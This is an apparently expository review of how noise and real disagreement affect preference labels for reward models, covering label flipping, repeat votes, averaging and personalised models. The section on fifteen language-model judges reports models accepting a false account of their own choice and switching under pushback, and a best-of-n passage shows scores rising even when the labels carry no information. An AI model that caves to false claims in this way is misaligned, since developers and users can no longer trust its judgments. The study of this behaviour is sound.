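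p′ = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5).

If p is 90% and e is 16.3%, then p′ is 77%. The gap in Bradley-Terry score falls from 2.20 to 1.21, a drop of 45%, even for a model that learns perfectly from the votes it gets. A still scores higher, as it will whenever e is below one half. The drop therefore mostly means that the model is less confident, which is appropriate when the votes are less reliable, and not that it is 45% worse at choosing.

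If a fraction e of votes is flipped at random, establishing the same lead in a fairly close pair takes about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many votes. That is 1.6 times as many with 10% flipped and 6.3 times as many with 30%.

With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model reversed its choice on 11% of the test pairs. About 6% went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell only slightly. As the share of flipped labels grew to 30%, the correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. The model seems to have relied more on length, a superficial clue, as the votes became less informative.

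Wu then used the smaller models to choose the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and scored the results with the model trained on unflipped labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and it disappeared at 50%, because flipping half of the labels at random leaves no information in them. More worryingly, all the models, even the one trained on random labels, gave their chosen replies higher scores as they chose from more replies, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. No people judged the chosen replies, and using the unflipped model as the judge favours models that resemble it.

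Flipping labels did much more harm on close calls than on clear ones. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model reversed its choice on 40% of the test pairs, nearly as many as after flipping half of all labels at random. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed only 23%. Wu takes this as a warning, because people are also most likely to accept a swap when their preference is weak.

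But an annotator who can't decide between two replies chooses more or less at random, so about half of the votes on such pairs would go each way. Wu reversed all the votes on these pairs, which is closer to annotators consistently preferring the worse reply when the choice is hard. This could happen if, for example, they all favoured longer replies. Ordinary indecision would do less damage than reversing every vote.

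### Fifteen language-model judges

Developers can also use language models as voters. Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of replies each. After a model chose reply B and explained why, Wu calmly thanked it for preferring A and asked what made A stronger. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. Models were more likely to accept it when their choice differed from the human vote, which Wu treats as a sign of a weak preference.

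The models could still see their first answer, so they could check what they had chosen. When that answer contained only the letter, without reasons, four of the fifteen models accepted the false account significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu's abstract mentions a surge "to over 50%" without saying that this was an extreme case. Six models almost always caught the mistake, whether or not their first answer included reasons.

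Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but said the other reply was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models because a coding error affected the other two. Some of these switches may have been justified, since many pairs were close.

As with the human annotators, the first vote was already on record. Nobody argues with the judge in an automatic pipeline that asks for only one vote, so the weakness matters more when a user or another model can reply. Most of the tested models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind current ones.

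### How often people repeat a choice

Asking people the same question again is a more direct test of stability. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one that drew on personal information about them and one that didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same reply 68.0% of the time.

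People who had called a reply "much better" favoured it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), and those who had called it "slightly better" did so in 17 of 29 (58.6%). We would expect this if close calls are less stable, but in a sample this small, a difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in six. People could also answer "about the same" the second time, so some of those who didn't repeat their choice may have become indifferent rather than switched to the other reply.

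Suppose, for simplicity, that a person picks their usual favourite with probability q and that there are no ties. The chance of making the same choice twice is

R = q² + (1 − q)².

A repeat rate of 68% gives q = 0.8, so about one vote in five would go against the person's usual favourite. Wu added flips to votes that already contained ordinary inconsistency, so this rate is not directly comparable with Wu's thresholds of 16% and 33%.

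A reward model that always predicted the person's usual favourite would match 80% of their next votes, so its accuracy can exceed the rate at which the person repeats their own votes.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two generated texts were on a 5-point scale, then rated some pairs again in the opposite order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for meaning. The ratings measured similarity rather than preference, so they show only that people can be fairly consistent when judging generated text.

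Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM, an existing collection of ratings of AI replies. One person had rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100. They examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them (57%). They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so this share can't be used to estimate how common such ratings are overall. Among all 683 comparable pairs of ratings, about 20% differed by at least 15 points.

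Data on repeated choices are harder to find for generated music and images. Nobody repeated a vote in the large survey of twelve music generators, and the repeated votes that Ma and colleagues collected may not have come from the original raters. The closest evidence is that listeners' two ratings of the same singing voice correlated at 0.49, which suggests that votes on music could be at least as unstable as votes on text.

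### Why averaging helps with noise but hides disagreement

A vote can split because people change their answers at random (label noise) or because they really disagree, and the two cases call for different treatment.

If five raters each have an 80% chance of picking the reply they all usually prefer, and their slips are independent, the majority will pick it 94% of the time. Adding more raters would bring that figure closer to 100%, because most slips are outvoted.

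Suppose half of all diners would rate a blue cheese burger 2 points above a plain one, and the other half would rate it 2 points below. The average difference is zero however many diners take part. A reward model trained on all their ratings would score the two burgers equally, and a third burger that everybody likes slightly more than the plain one would beat both. A generator trained on those scores would produce the third burger for everyone, although half of the diners would much rather have the blue cheese.

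The balance between noise and disagreement varies by kind of item. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) reanalyses pleasantness ratings by 55 people who smelled 480 molecules at two strengths. After accounting for each smell's average pleasantness and each person's generosity, 68% of the variance remained. When people smelled the same thing again, the remainders from their first and second ratings correlated at only 0.31. That implies about 21% of the total variance (0.68 × 0.31) was personal taste and 47% was noise.

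In the rough estimate for the study of nine cultures, personal taste accounted for more of the variation in ratings than noise did, but the figure for how consistently people rate the same smell came from a test with only six odours. For a large and varied set of smells, much of the apparent disagreement between people may arise because each person rates the same smell differently on different occasions.

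### Repeated questions and several raters

Developers can separate noise from disagreement by repeating only some of their questions. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which collects people's preferences about what a household robot should do unprompted, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for every participant and gives more weight to people who answer the repeats consistently. This is fairer than favoring people who agree with the majority, because someone with unusual but steady preferences keeps their influence.

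Consistency can still be a misleading reason to trust an annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators in another collection, PluriHarms, by how consistently they rated the harmfulness of similar prompts. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on a 100-point scale, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They think this suggests that inconsistency biases the results. But someone who rates almost everything as 100 will look very consistent, while someone who makes finer distinctions is more likely to give similar prompts different ratings. The filter may therefore have removed people with moderate opinions as well as careless annotators. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such filtering improves reward models.

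Repeating a question also doesn't reveal whether annotators interpret it differently. One annotator may always read "helpful" as informative and another as kind. Both will give the same answers each time, so the solution is to word the question more clearly.

Averaging several people's ratings of an item is more reliable than using one person's rating. In *AUV-Bench* (2026), professional designers rated the appearance of user interfaces. Reliability was between 0.33 and 0.43 for a single rating, depending on the quality they were rating, and between 0.60 and 0.69 for the average of three. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports an increase from 0.31 to 0.81 for replies people heard and from 0.24 to 0.74 for replies they read, which corresponds to averaging about nine raters.

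The developer has to store each person's votes with an anonymous identifier, not just the average, to preserve real disagreement. Extra raters are most valuable for the test set, where a wrong label distorts the measured accuracy. During training, a reward model averages over similar items, so a developer with a fixed budget may do better to collect one vote on each of many pairs.

### Recording confidence and ties

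Asking raters how much better their choice is takes little effort and helps identify unstable votes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the "much better" votes to train and test its model, because slight preferences were less likely to recur. Under the simple model above, a vote's value is proportional to 2R − 1, so a slight preference still carries about a third as much information as a strong one (0.17 against 0.48). Giving slight preferences less weight would use that information without treating them as certain.

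Raters' behaviour may also reveal uncertainty. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two replies before choosing between them. Annotators who disagreed with each other more often went back and forth between the replies at least twice, whereas those who agreed did more rereading in general. A music arena could record how often listeners switch between clips, though they may also switch because they enjoy both.

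Researchers disagree about whether to allow ties. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026), which collected 34,608 votes on images, left out a "no preference" option so that people couldn't give up on a decision too early. Forcing a choice makes sense when many people judge each pair, because even a faint preference will show up in the total. But with one vote per pair, a forced choice between equally good images creates a label that looks as certain as any other.

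In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators compared pairs of images and could call a tie. All five gave the same answer for 42.4% of the pairs, and at least four did for 65.6%. When the researchers instead worked out the answers from separate ratings of each image, at least four annotators agreed on only 52.7% of the same pairs. Direct comparison seems to produce more agreement than rating, but people who agree on an answer can still change it a week later.

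### Reward models for groups and individuals

A reward model can also represent disagreement by giving different people different scores. One way is to add a personal term to the usual formula:

P(rater r prefers A) = σ(shared score of A − shared score of B + personal adjustment of r).

The adjustment measures how much more this rater likes A relative to B than people in general do. In the burger example, where A is the blue cheese burger, it is +2 for half the diners and −2 for the other half. A model with only shared scores predicts a 50% chance that any given diner prefers A, while one that includes each diner's adjustment predicts 88% or 12%.

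Learning those adjustments takes many votes from each person. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) describes models trained on about 140 ratings by one person. Their predictions correlated with that person's other ratings at only 0.20 to 0.40. The average rating of five people was easier to predict. The study suggests that personal models may need far more data, but noise in the ratings would also limit the correlation.

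A model of groups needs fewer votes from each person. It learns a separate set of scores for each group and uses a few votes to estimate which group a new user belongs to. This works if tastes follow a small number of patterns, as they seemed to in the study of chords. The model still needs several votes per person, because it can find a group of folk lovers only if the same people vote for several folk songs.

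Other models predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. Such a model could show that the blue cheese burger divides opinion while the plain one doesn't, even if it can't predict who likes which. The developer would still have to decide whether to serve everyone the plain burger or offer both.

Personal information can help predict preferences, but people don't always prefer output that uses it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the reply that drew on their personal information in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. When the system was instructed to use as much personal information as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

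The study's reward model scores whether a reply uses the user's information appropriately, taking that information into account. For participants outside the training data, it correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, compared with 59.6% for a language model used as a judge. By the formula for repeated choices, a perfect model would reach about 85%. The reward model uses the same weights for every user, so it could still miss that one person enjoys personal touches while another finds them intrusive.
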